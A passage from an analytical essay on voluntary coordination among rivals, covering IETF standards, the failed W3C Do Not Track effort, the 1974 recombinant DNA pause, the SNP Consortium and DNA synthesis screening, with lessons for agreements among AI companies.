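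Deciding by rough consensus makes it hard for a company to win by sending more people. Resnick imagines an engineer who loses an argument over an algorithm and recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, including some from sales and marketing, to email the list in support. When the chair asks them for new technical information, nobody has any, so the chair can declare rough consensus against the hundred. If five people warn that a protocol will congest the network and nobody answers their objection, a hundred supporters are not enough to proceed. Resnick also rules out trades in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals, because both flaws then end up in the standard.

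All of this depends heavily on the chair's judgment. Resnick, who worked for the chipmaker Qualcomm, admits that IETF groups had begun to act as if they were voting and quite often let the majority win without considering the minority's concerns.

An engineer who disagrees with an IETF decision can appeal to the chair, then to the responsible member of the steering group (IESG), then to the whole steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. The board can annul a steering group decision but cannot substitute its own. The IETF also makes its minutes, mailing lists and written contributions public, so an appellant can point to exactly what the group ignored. Unlike the Red Cross, which needs confidentiality to get into prisons, a standards body has little need for it because firms can take part without disclosing their secrets. The IESG (2025) announced that it would not process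 any appeal containing a legal claim, and would send the complainant to the company that handles the IETF's legal affairs.

Patents are the main secret that can ruin a standard. A firm could steer a group towards a technique it had patented, wait for everyone to adopt it and then demand royalties. *Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017) therefore requires participants to disclose any relevant patent that they know they or their employer holds. They do not have to search for patents, but they must also disclose any that someone in their job would reasonably be expected to know about, so an employer cannot avoid disclosure by keeping its engineers ignorant. An engineer whose employer forbids disclosure has to stay out of the discussion. Anyone who breaks the rule risks sanctions within the IETF, and a court may refuse to enforce the patent.

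Here too, the IETF relies on what firms have built rather than on an inspector. It does not judge whether a patent is valid or a licence is fair. If different organisations have built the technology, the steering group presumes that the licence terms were reasonable, though anyone may challenge this.

### Why internet standards need no police

*There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) takes its title from experienced participants' usual reply to newcomers to the IETF, who often expect it to enforce its standards. Nobody can penalise a firm for ignoring a standard, but a company that wants a website has to make it work with the browsers people use, so it follows the standards that those browsers follow.

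In the earlier example of two rivals, a firm got 5 for breaking the deal alone and 3 for keeping it, so keeping it was the better choice only when d^k was at least 0.5. If the deal is instead a shared protocol, a firm that abandons it alone might get only 2, because its products no longer work with anyone else's. The threshold for d^k then falls to (2 − 3)/(2 − 1) = −1. Any discount factor and any detection delay meet that condition, so the firms need neither patience nor a verifier, and customers will notice the incompatibility anyway.

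Getting firms to adopt the standard in the first place is harder. Suppose two firms get 3 each if both adopt it and 1 each if neither does. If only one adopts, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. If p is the chance that the other firm adopts, a firm can expect 3p from adopting and 2p + (1 − p) from staying out, so adopting is at least as good when p is at least one half. Public drafts and working products help because they give each firm evidence that others are about to adopt, but often this is not enough. Nottingham writes that for every success such as HTML, the language of web pages, hundreds of published standards never caught on.

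He thinks voluntary adoption is healthy, because a bad standard does little harm if firms can ignore it. Compulsory standards would also give companies and governments more reason to manipulate the process. (Competition law is another reason to keep adoption voluntary.) But he warns that parties who don't want to cooperate can easily subvert a voluntary process.

### A request with nothing behind it

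Do Not Track tested that warning. Web pages often load advertisements and invisible code from other companies. An advertising company with code on a news site, a travel site and a medical site can link a person's visits to all three and build a profile. Under the proposal, the browser would attach a short signal to every request it sent. "DNT: 1" meant that the user preferred not to be tracked, "DNT: 0" meant that the user allowed it, and no signal meant that the user had expressed no preference.

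W3C set up its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011. Its participants included Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla, Adobe and Yahoo, as well as academics and consumer groups. The group worked on two documents, one on the format of the Do Not Track signal and one on what a company should do when it received the signal.

The signal's format was fairly easy to define, and the group had substantially completed it by 2013. According to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), all the major browsers came to offer the setting. But a browser maker gives up very little by adding a checkbox, while an advertising company that obeys the signal loses data it could have sold or used.

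Advertising companies therefore had the same incentive as the parties in the original example, since each could gain by breaking the deal alone. Users can't easily tell when a company does this, because the web page loads either way.

The final specification did little to change this. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) lets a site publish a machine-readable statement of whether it tracks users, which rules it claims to follow, and who has audited it. The audit field is optional, and the rest of the statement is self-reported. The editors, from Adobe and Apple, acknowledge that the signal alone does nothing for a user's privacy. They leave it to separate "compliance regimes" to define what a company must do. The group's own attempt at one, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), describes practices to which a company "may claim adherence".

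#### What counts as tracking

Fielding and Singer define tracking as collecting data on a user's activity across "multiple distinct contexts", and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A context is a set of pages and services under the same control. A shop that records what a customer bought there is therefore not tracking. A large company that combines records from its own search engine, video site and email service is apparently not tracking either, as long as users can easily discover that all three belong to it. An advertising network that links a user's visits to unrelated sites clearly is tracking. The definition would therefore have restricted independent networks more than the biggest internet companies, although some of those companies also ran advertising networks.

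In 2013, the dispute was over how much data advertisers could keep under Do Not Track. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a consortium of seven trade groups according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Digital Advertising Alliance Leaves the Do Not Track Working Group*, put forward its own proposal. *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), an update from the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the proposal would have limited how companies retained the addresses of pages a user visited, but let them continue to collect and use general conclusions about the user, such as "interested in travel". The working group rejected the proposal on 16 July 2013, after nearly two years, thousands of emails and eight face-to-face meetings.

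The proposal shows how far apart the sides were. Someone who switches on a setting called Do Not Track probably doesn't expect companies to keep a list of their interests, but those interests were what advertisers valued.

#### Who gets to choose the default

In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers might tolerate losing a small minority of users, but many people never change their settings, so the default could lead a large share of users to send the signal. Perkins Coie linked the alliance's 2013 proposal to a rise in the number of people sending it.

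The final specification ruled out automatic defaults by requiring browsers to leave the preference unset until the user makes a deliberate choice. Fielding and Singer allow an exception for a product whose name makes the choice obvious, such as "SuperDoNotTrack". They argue that a company will respect the signal only if it believes a person meant to send it, so a default would add eight bytes to every request with no effect.

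This argument is sound for a voluntary signal, because recipients can ignore the signal whenever they think it is too common. That also means the companies the signal was supposed to restrain could effectively veto how many people used it. A law could have set the default either way, whether or not advertisers found it convincing.

### The alliance leaves

W3C brought in Peter Swire, a law professor and experienced negotiator, as co-chair in November 2012. By September 2013 he had resigned to join a task force on the National Security Agency's data collection, according to MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative* (2013). Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped write the original proposal, had publicly left the group that summer.

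The alliance withdrew on 17 September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote to W3C that the group could no longer produce a workable solution and that the alliance would convene its own forum. He accused Swire of rejecting the alliance's efforts out of hand and abandoning W3C's accepted procedure. Swire replied that the alliance had chosen his actions as "the most convenient excuse" (message preserved in a thread from Hobaugh, 2013).

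W3C (2013) announced new chairs the next day. The three co-chairs now came from Intel, Adobe and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. W3C's chief executive promised "renewed momentum", but Swire and others doubted it, Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported. Some of the advertising associations on the alliance's board stayed in the group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. In a later poll, Microsoft favoured continuing. The alliance kept opposing the talks from outside, and in June 2014 it asked W3C to drop the project, Associations Now (2014) reported.

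The group continued for more than four years after that. It brought the signal's specification to W3C's candidate stage in August 2015 and the compliance document to the same stage in April 2016. By then, four of the compliance document's five editors had stepped down. The group's last charter, W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016), assigned it a tenth of one W3C staff member's time.

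W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. In the closing notice, Jia (2019) explained that "adoption has not proceeded". Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser the following month, according to the University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020). The page also explains that websites can identify people by combining small details of their browsers, including the Do Not Track setting. A company that ignored the request could therefore use it to help track the person who had made it.

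### Bad chairing, opposed interests or missing law

The advertising alliance blamed the convenor, with some justification. Leadership changed at a critical moment, and Inside Privacy's *Digital Advertising Alliance Leaves Do Not Track Group* reports that privacy advocates and Swire also thought the group was not working. The group also had chairs from organizations with a stake in the outcome, since Adobe sold advertising and analytics software and the Center for Democracy and Technology campaigned on privacy.

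It is difficult to blame the chairing for the fact that few companies adopted the Do Not Track compliance rules. The World Wide Web Consortium had worked with many of the same people to produce the Do Not Track signal, which every major browser adopted, and it finished a compliance document even after the Digital Advertising Alliance had left. A better chair might have kept the advertisers in the talks for longer and perhaps got a written compromise, but each company would still have been free to ignore it.

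Rough consensus was also a poor fit for this dispute. Evidence can persuade an engineer that a protocol won't congest the network, but no technical answer will remove an advertiser's objection that a rule will cost it money, because the advertiser may be right. If the chair overrules the objection, the advertiser can still carry on tracking.

Privacy groups blamed the advertisers' interests. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* argued that the group would have finished a year earlier if Google, Yahoo and the large advertising companies had really wanted to give consumers more control. The Oxford authors are more sympathetic, pointing out that many news outlets and other publishers depend on advertising and that an outright ban on tracking would devastate them. On either account, obeying the signal was expensive for the companies that had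 to do so.

The advertisers also had a comfortable alternative to an agreement, since they could return to the opt-out scheme they already ran. The browser makers' alternative took longer to build. Apple and Mozilla later blocked many trackers in the browser itself, which did not depend on anyone else's cooperation.

Rivals with opposed interests can still reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But advertisers faced no penalty for refusing Do Not Track. The Center for Digital Democracy called for federal action, and Congress considered Do Not Track bills but passed none. With no law in prospect, the advertisers were comparing the group's rules with business as usual rather than with something worse that a legislature might impose.

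Later events support this explanation, although a general privacy law was evidently not enough when companies could seek consent in other ways, such as through pop-up banners. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and W3C extended the group's charter so that it could adapt the signal to European consent rules, but adoption still did not follow. California went further and required businesses to honour a similar browser signal, Global Privacy Control, as a request not to sell the user's data. Like Do Not Track, this signal does not itself block trackers, but a company that ignores it risks enforcement by the state. In 2022 the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included a failure to honour it.

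So the convenor's mistakes probably mattered least. Advertisers had too little to gain from keeping the agreement, and no law required them to keep it.

Nottingham suggests one way to combine the two approaches. Engineers first write a voluntary standard and see whether it works. A regulator can then accept compliance with it as evidence that a firm has met a legal duty. This keeps lawmakers out of the technical drafting and gives firms a reason to adopt the standard. It would have given advertisers a reason to settle the argument over what counts as tracking, though it would not have ended that argument by itself.

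### AI rivals with a shared protocol

AI companies have already used a neutral host when their aim was compatibility. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that houses software projects shared by many companies, set up the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI systems to connect to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed a format for the instruction files that coding agents read, and the payments company Block contributed an open-source agent. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, and the foundation had more than a hundred members within a few months.

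Members' fees pay for the foundation. A governing board that includes the largest funders decides on the budget, member recruitment and which new projects to accept. Each project keeps control of its own technical direction. By the definitions used here, this makes the foundation close to a trade association. It can be neutral between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is not independent of them.

That is probably good enough for a protocol. OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's protocol in March 2025, while Anthropic still owned it, because a tool built once could then work with both companies' models. Moving the protocol to a shared host reduced the remaining risk that Anthropic might change it to suit itself. No company had to reveal how it trained its models or give up a product.

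An agreement to slow down or take expensive precautions would create the same incentives as Do Not Track. A company could gain an advantage by quietly breaking it, and its customers would notice nothing wrong and might even prefer the result. Thousands of developers would find out if OpenAI dropped the shared protocol, because their tools would stop working, but the Agentic AI Foundation would have no way of knowing if OpenAI trained a model it had promised not to train.

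## Scientific consortia: the recombinant DNA pause and the SNP Consortium

Advertising companies would not give up data that they could sell, but in 1974 molecular biologists temporarily gave up some of the most exciting experiments in their field, without inspectors or a law. In 1999 a group of competing drug companies jointly paid for a map of human genetic variation and gave it away. Scientific bodies brought the parties together both times. The biologists agreed to restraint, in which each party gives up something it wants, while the drug companies agreed to pooling, in which each party pays in and expects to get back more than it paid.

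### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In June 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University described his work on the technique at a conference in New Hampshire. The participants held an extra session on the risks, and its co-chairs wrote to the presidents of the US National Academy of Sciences and its medical counterpart. They warned that hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers", according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

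The Academy returned the question to molecular biologists by forming a committee under Paul Berg, another Stanford scientist. Two years earlier, Berg had tried restraint on his own by giving up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that other scientists were now requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into bacteria, to do the same kind of experiment. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His restraint had not reduced the danger much, because others were ready to go ahead.

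Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 and published an open letter in *Science* on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to "join us in agreeing not to initiate" two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other work could continue. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique together.

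Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and "universally observed". Nobody was checking, so this means only that no breach came to light.

### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

The conference the letter had called for took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists from several countries attended, with some lawyers, physicians and journalists. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid for it, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

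The scientists had a circular problem, since they could not measure the danger of an experiment without doing experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, asking how anyone could determine the reality "without taking a minimum of risk". The conference's answer was to replace the choice between banning and permitting with a scale. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives its two principles:

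- Scientists should treat containment as an essential part of the design of an experiment.
- The containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

Containment could be physical or biological. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice, for experiments of minimal risk, to isolated rooms with airlocks, for the most dangerous permitted work. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Each could partly substitute for the other, so a scientist using a weaker strain of bacteria might need a less secure room. The conference also recommended that scientists continue to defer a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any existing laboratory, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

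The risk estimates were largely guesses. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the participants expected to judge risk by intuition at first and revise the levels as they learned more. This made agreement easier, because a scientist who thought a level too strict could expect a chance to use data to argue for a lower one later.

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar discussions, turning a request from colleagues into a condition of receiving a grant. Not all other countries adopted the American rules. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the European Molecular Biology Organization's advisers compared the American guidelines with a British set and left each country to choose. The European Science Foundation recommended the British set, then in January 1977 created a liaison committee that included the NIH.

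### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974. Both developers of the technique had signed the letter, and scientists who wanted the plasmids often had to ask someone close to the committee. A request for materials therefore showed what the scientist planned to do. Some companies that make DNA now screen their customers' orders for the same reason.

Academic biologists also had little use for a secret result. Scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal the violation to benefit from it. Unlike the cheat in the earlier two-rival example, a biologist would have gained almost nothing before being caught, so a verifier would have added little.

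The scientists also shared a funder. Sturdy (2025) writes in *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* that by the late 1950s the NIH sponsored the vast majority of government-funded medical research in the United States. The 1974 letter included no penalty, but a biologist who ignored it would soon need another grant, and the NIH could refuse one. It is hard to tell how much this threat mattered before 1976, since the NIH seems not to have needed to carry it out.

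Finally, the pause was short. Asilomar took place seven months after the letter was published, and the organisers aimed to let the work resume. A short pause requires each party to give up less, though it also leaves anyone who cheats with less future cooperation to lose. But the biologists' cooperation would outlast the pause, because they would depend on the same colleagues, journals and funder for the rest of their careers.

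The Biological Weapons Convention shows what happens without these conditions. It came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar, as *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out. States negotiated the convention, while individual scientists organised Asilomar, and neither had a verifier. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it. Its weapons scientists did not need to publish, and the government that funded them was the one breaking the treaty.

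### Scientists as judges in their own case

The members of Berg's committee were parties to the deal, so the committee was not a proper convenor by the definitions used here. They called for the pause, observed it, organised the conference and drafted its conclusions. After the participants voted on a provisional statement at Asilomar, the organisers rewrote it to reflect the votes and written comments. The National Academy of Sciences mostly lent its authority. The executive committee of its life sciences assembly approved the summary on 20 May 1975, according to the Academy's note on the document.

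Some of the organisers' colleagues also had money at stake. Sturdy writes that Stanford's director of technology licensing urged Cohen and Boyer to apply for patents on their method and on the organisms it might produce. In 1976, the year of the NIH guidelines, Boyer and a venture capitalist founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA. The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money but were voluntary for companies that did not.

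The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that the pause went against most of the scientists' immediate interests. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had complained that safety precautions would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available" and delay the research. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he argued that scientists trying to control cancer ought to accept some risk, even if a few people died. Berg and his colleagues rejected that view, and their request for a pause was more credible because they were giving up the same experiments as everyone else. In 1974, hardly anyone outside the field could have said which experiments were dangerous.

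This defends the scientists' sincerity better than it defends their agenda. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history from 2025, observes that the conference discussed the conditions under which the research should proceed, not whether it should, and that some scientists who were not there disagreed with that aim. The organisers also set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. They can hardly have overlooked the ethical questions, since Berg had wanted to discuss the possible benefits of changing genes with viruses at the 1973 meeting, and around that time was corresponding with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of the new genetics. The narrow agenda probably helped 150 people to agree in four days, but it limited their agreement to the part of the problem that laboratory safety could solve.

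The public had almost no part in the debate over recombinant DNA until it became a local issue. As the NIH issued its guidelines, a dispute among Boston-area biologists prompted the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, to consider its own rules. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the lasting effect was to turn a matter of national research policy into one of urban public health. The city set up a review board of non-specialist residents, and in 1977 it let the research proceed with a few safeguards beyond the national ones. The residents ended up close to the scientists' position, which suggests that Asilomar's rules were reasonable, but they also managed to understand the subject, which weakens the case for leaving the public out.

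Asked in March 1977 whether raising the alarm had been right, Berg said that it was right at the time, but that he did not know what he would answer "if I had to do it over again", according to the magazine Distillations. Later commentators have viewed the precautions more favourably than the choice of participants and topics. When scientists and others met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, they included biological weapons in the programme.

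### A map that every drug company needed

The second case began with a fear of other people's patents. A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP (pronounced "snip"), is a place in the genome where people differ by one DNA letter. SNPs occur about once every thousand letters. Drug companies wanted a map of them because a patient's variants may affect the risk of disease and the response to a drug.

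Small biotechnology firms had been filing patents on fragments of human DNA by the thousand since the early 1990s. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in the French firm Genset to build private SNP databases and patent the useful SNPs. Drug makers feared that they would have to buy licences from many owners before they could sell a product. Sturdy recounts that in September 1997 advisers to the American genome programme decided to create a public SNP collection. A Merck executive led the discussion, and Merck had already paid universities to publish another kind of DNA data.

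Each company could have made its own map. Morgan (2003), in *The Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Consortium*, puts the cost at about $250 million, citing an estimate from the company that became GlaxoSmithKline. Morgan worked for the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity that offered $14 million towards a shared map. In April 1999 ten drug companies and the trust announced the SNP Consortium.

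The SNP Consortium's *Program Summary* (1999) lists $44 million in planned funding, made up of the trust's money and $3 million from each company over two years. Of that, $31.5 million was for finding the SNPs and $6.9 million for placing them on the genome. Motorola, IBM and Amersham Pharmacia Biotech joined later. If each paid the same fee, the total was $53 million, which is consistent with the figure of more than $50 million in *Openness as infrastructure*.

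| | Target (two years from April 1999) | Progress by July 2000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNPs found | 300,000 | Over 140,000 | 1,023,950 candidates by November 2000 |
| SNPs mapped | 150,000 | 102,719 | About 1.25 million by the end of the project, by Morgan's count |

The July 2000 figures come from *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000), a press release from NHGRI, the US government's genome institute. The consortium had planned to find 146,250 SNPs by the end of June and was almost exactly on schedule. It was well ahead of schedule in mapping them. The consortium and the public Human Genome Project then combined their results in a map of 1.42 million SNPs.

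The consortium also came very close to its target of 95% accuracy. When its research centres and two other laboratories tested 1,585 of its SNPs on the original DNA samples, 1,500 (94.6%) proved real.

Morgan contrasts the result with the Glaxo estimate, which was for 150,000 mapped SNPs. On those figures, each mapped SNP would have cost a company working alone about $1,670, while the consortium spent about $35. Pooling does not explain all of the difference. Between 1999 and 2001 the Human Genome Project published most of the human sequence at public expense, so the consortium could map a SNP by searching for the matching sequence on a computer instead of using a laboratory method that cost about $193 per SNP. A single company could also have used the public sequence, but it would still have had to find the SNPs.

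### How the consortium kept its members equal

The companies had reason to distrust each other, because a member that saw the data a few months early could have started work on a drug target or filed a patent before the rest. The consortium dealt with this by giving no member early access to the data.

Outside laboratories did the scientific work. The Whitehead Institute, Washington University in St. Louis and the Sanger Centre in England each took a third of the search for SNPs, Stanford mapped the SNPs to the genome, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory held the data. Neither the members nor the three centres that found the SNPs were to have early access to unpublished results, and members got each release at the same time as the public. Morgan, an insider who sat on the consortium's scientific committee, said that nobody saw the data ahead of anybody else. No member appears to have complained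 of a leak.

The contracts with the laboratories included quarterly production targets. If a laboratory fell behind, the consortium could move its work to another laboratory or end the contract. Checking the targets was easy because the consortium was counting SNPs that it had paid for and received.

Arthur Holden, a professional manager, ran the consortium as chairman and chief executive. Bioprocess Online's *SNP Consortium Announced* (1999) describes a board of members' representatives with an independent chairman. Decisions needed a majority vote with two thirds of the members present, and members could withdraw only if the project underperformed. The consortium was therefore neutral between the companies but not independent of them. It was formally a multi-stakeholder body because the Wellcome Trust was a member, but at the start the Trust was the only charity alongside ten companies.

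The trust had its own interest in the project because the Sanger Centre, a laboratory it already supported, received a third of the budget for finding SNPs. That share, about $10.5 million, took up most of the trust's contribution. The production targets and the equal division of work limited the scope for favouritism.

#### Patents that nobody meant to own

Publishing a discovery normally prevents anyone else from patenting it later. But publishing SNPs before mapping them would have been risky. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, explains the danger with a university and a company that each have part of a gene. If the university publishes its part, the company can add it to its own, complete the gene and file a patent that it could not have filed otherwise. The consortium therefore used patent law to fix the date of each discovery while keeping the discovery secret for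 a while:

1. A laboratory found a batch of SNPs, and the consortium filed a provisional patent application that described them.
2. While the application remained confidential, the laboratories worked out where the SNPs lay on the genome.
3. The consortium replaced the provisional application with a full one before it lapsed after a year.
4. Once the SNPs were ready for release, the consortium would convert the application into a "statutory invention registration". This gave up the right to a patent but still counted against rivals' claims from the original filing date.

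The filing dates show that the consortium worked close to the deadline. *Identification and mapping of single nucleotide polymorphisms in the human genome* (Wang, 2002), one of its applications, lists seven provisional filings, the first from 9 August 1999. The consortium filed the full application on 8 August 2000.

Secrecy also helped the consortium because competitors could not tell which SNPs it had already found, and so which were still worth patenting. But it hurt scientists who needed data at once. Laboratories in the Human Genome Project released new sequence within 24 hours, while the consortium at first released SNPs once a quarter. Eisenberg notes that until each release, these scientists had only the private databases to turn to.

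The companies acted out of self-interest. Morgan says that they could have broken American antitrust law by sharing the map only among themselves, which was one reason to release it to everyone. Sturdy argues that the large drug makers were defending their position against biotechnology firms that might otherwise have charged them for access. Eisenberg noticed that it was often the laggards in a DNA race who praised the public domain, and that the consortium had started late. Craig Venter, whose company Celera was building its own database, dismissed the consortium as a "relatively minor research project". The consortium was neutral among its members but not between them and firms like Celera. This did not harm its work, because it did not need those firms' cooperation.

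### Why pooling is easier than restraint

Each drug company could expect to gain by joining. Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* described the choice as spending a few million dollars together or tens of millions alone. Companies could still be tempted to let others pay, because non-members got the map free on the same day as members. A Merck executive had led the discussion in 1997, but Merck is not on the 1999 or 2000 member lists.

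Ten companies may have paid the $3 million fee anyway because each believed that joining made the map enough more likely to be completed to justify the expense. If the map was worth $250 million to a company, which is what a private map would have cost, joining was worthwhile if it raised the probability of completion by at least 1.2 percentage points. If the map was worth $30 million, a low reading of Russo's "tens of millions", joining had to raise the probability by at least 10 points. With only about ten likely members, a company could easily believe that its refusal would make that much difference. The trust's $14 million helped by making the whole project more likely to go ahead. Members also got a say in the quality of a map that they might have to defend before drug regulators.

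A biologist in 1974 had different incentives. Doing a forbidden experiment first would have brought fame whatever the others did, and the reduction in risk from one person's restraint went almost entirely to other people. A charity could not have changed this by paying part of the cost. Biologists held back because they could be found out and have trouble getting their next grant, and also in large part out of conscience.

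The two kinds of agreement also require different checks. The SNP Consortium had to know whether its members had paid and its laboratories had delivered, and it could see both from its own accounts. No drug company had to let an outsider into its research. Verifying the moratorium would have meant confirming that no capable laboratory in the world was doing the paused experiments. The biologists managed without such checks because their field was small, open and dependent on public grants. The companies being asked to slow AI development, by contrast, have their own money and can profit from results they never publish.

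The success of pooling also led mainly to more of it. By 2003 the Wellcome Trust was negotiating with companies over a similar consortium for the structures of human proteins. In 2005, according to NHGRI, the SNP Consortium was still passing on donations of $100,000 each from Pfizer and Bristol-Myers Squibb to a larger public map of human variation. Throughout, its members remained free to compete over any drugs the maps might help them find.

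## DNA synthesis companies and an independent screening body

The drug companies behind the SNP Consortium each expected to use the map they paid for. A company that makes DNA to order benefits much less from checking its orders. Customers send it a sequence of DNA letters, and it builds the molecule and ships it to them. Nearly all of this DNA goes into ordinary research, but the same machines can make a toxin gene or pieces of a virus. A careful company therefore compares every order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. If these checks stop a terrorist, its competitors benefit as much as it does, even if they check nothing.

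Most of the expense of screening comes after the software flags an order, because a human expert then has to review it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) that falling DNA prices left companies little margin to pay for such experts. In 2020, respondents to a US government consultation said that screening was taking up a growing share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues call this a free-rider problem in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026). A company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner, and it may attract the customers whose orders other companies would question.

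Companies still had reasons to screen. In 2002 scientists in New York State made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to have a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. A disaster traced to mail-order DNA would hurt every seller. Unlike the advertisers in the Do Not Track talks, the companies also had to worry about the law. A 2004 US statute set a minimum of 25 years in prison for making smallpox virus without permission, and it defined the virus so broadly that DNA makers feared they might help to commit the crime by filling an ordinary order. According to Epstein and colleagues, the industry's early efforts were partly meant to ensure that any further government rules would be sensible.

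### Two codes in 2009

Seven companies formed the first industry consortium in 2006, and it worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. It relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* recounts. In 2007, five German companies started another, the International Association Synthetic Biology. They drafted a code of conduct and finalised it with a public policy school at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009). Under the code, software compared each order with a public database of all known sequences, and a human expert then judged the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company had to investigate the customer before making the DNA.

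In the summer of 2009, when the German code was almost finished, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper one. Software alone would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would keep up to date. This was faster because it needed no experts, but less thorough. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war".

Critics of the cheaper code objected that many companies were already doing better, and its backers withdrew it by September. Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reported that the German association adopted its own code on 3 November, although other companies at the meeting would not say which standard they would choose. On 19 November GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its Harmonized Screening Protocol restored the human expert's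 role and closely resembled the German code. Members had to check customers' names against national lists, compare every order with databases of known sequences, and keep the records for eight years.

Price competition alone would have favoured the cheaper code. It most likely failed because of government attention, since a visibly weak code would have been an argument for stricter law. American officials had been working on screening guidance since 2007 and published a draft eight days after the IGSC was founded. In their founding statement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five companies mentioned more than three years of consultation with the FBI and two other departments.

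### What a large market share leaves out

The IGSC's founders claimed about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) still attributes the majority to the consortium. But a person with bad intentions can choose a supplier that doesn't follow its protocol. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA providers had publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without saying so, but researchers interviewed across 15 African countries described little or no screening by the companies they bought from.

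Membership is also a weak guarantee of screening. Companies must show that they can screen before they join, but the consortium does not require them to show it again, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

In a test published in 2024, three researchers, including Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that 36 of 38 companies would supply material from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The 36 included 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. The IGSC called the study misleading, saying its members had screened correctly and knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories. Zakaria and colleagues describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory.

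Both sides of this argument had a stake in it. The IGSC was defending its member companies, and Esvelt had founded SecureDNA, which offers its own screening system. The IGSC had set up a working group to develop a common test for screening software, and in 2024 this group became a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. Epstein and colleagues found that the new body had published a roadmap but no test by June 2026.

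An independent verifier would also have trouble using publicity as a sanction, because naming a company that fails to screen would show terrorists where to order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The funder wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which companies are lax. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a safer approach by listing the providers that had declared their compliance with US rules, which helps honest buyers without declaring any particular company careless.

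### A charity and a foundation in Geneva

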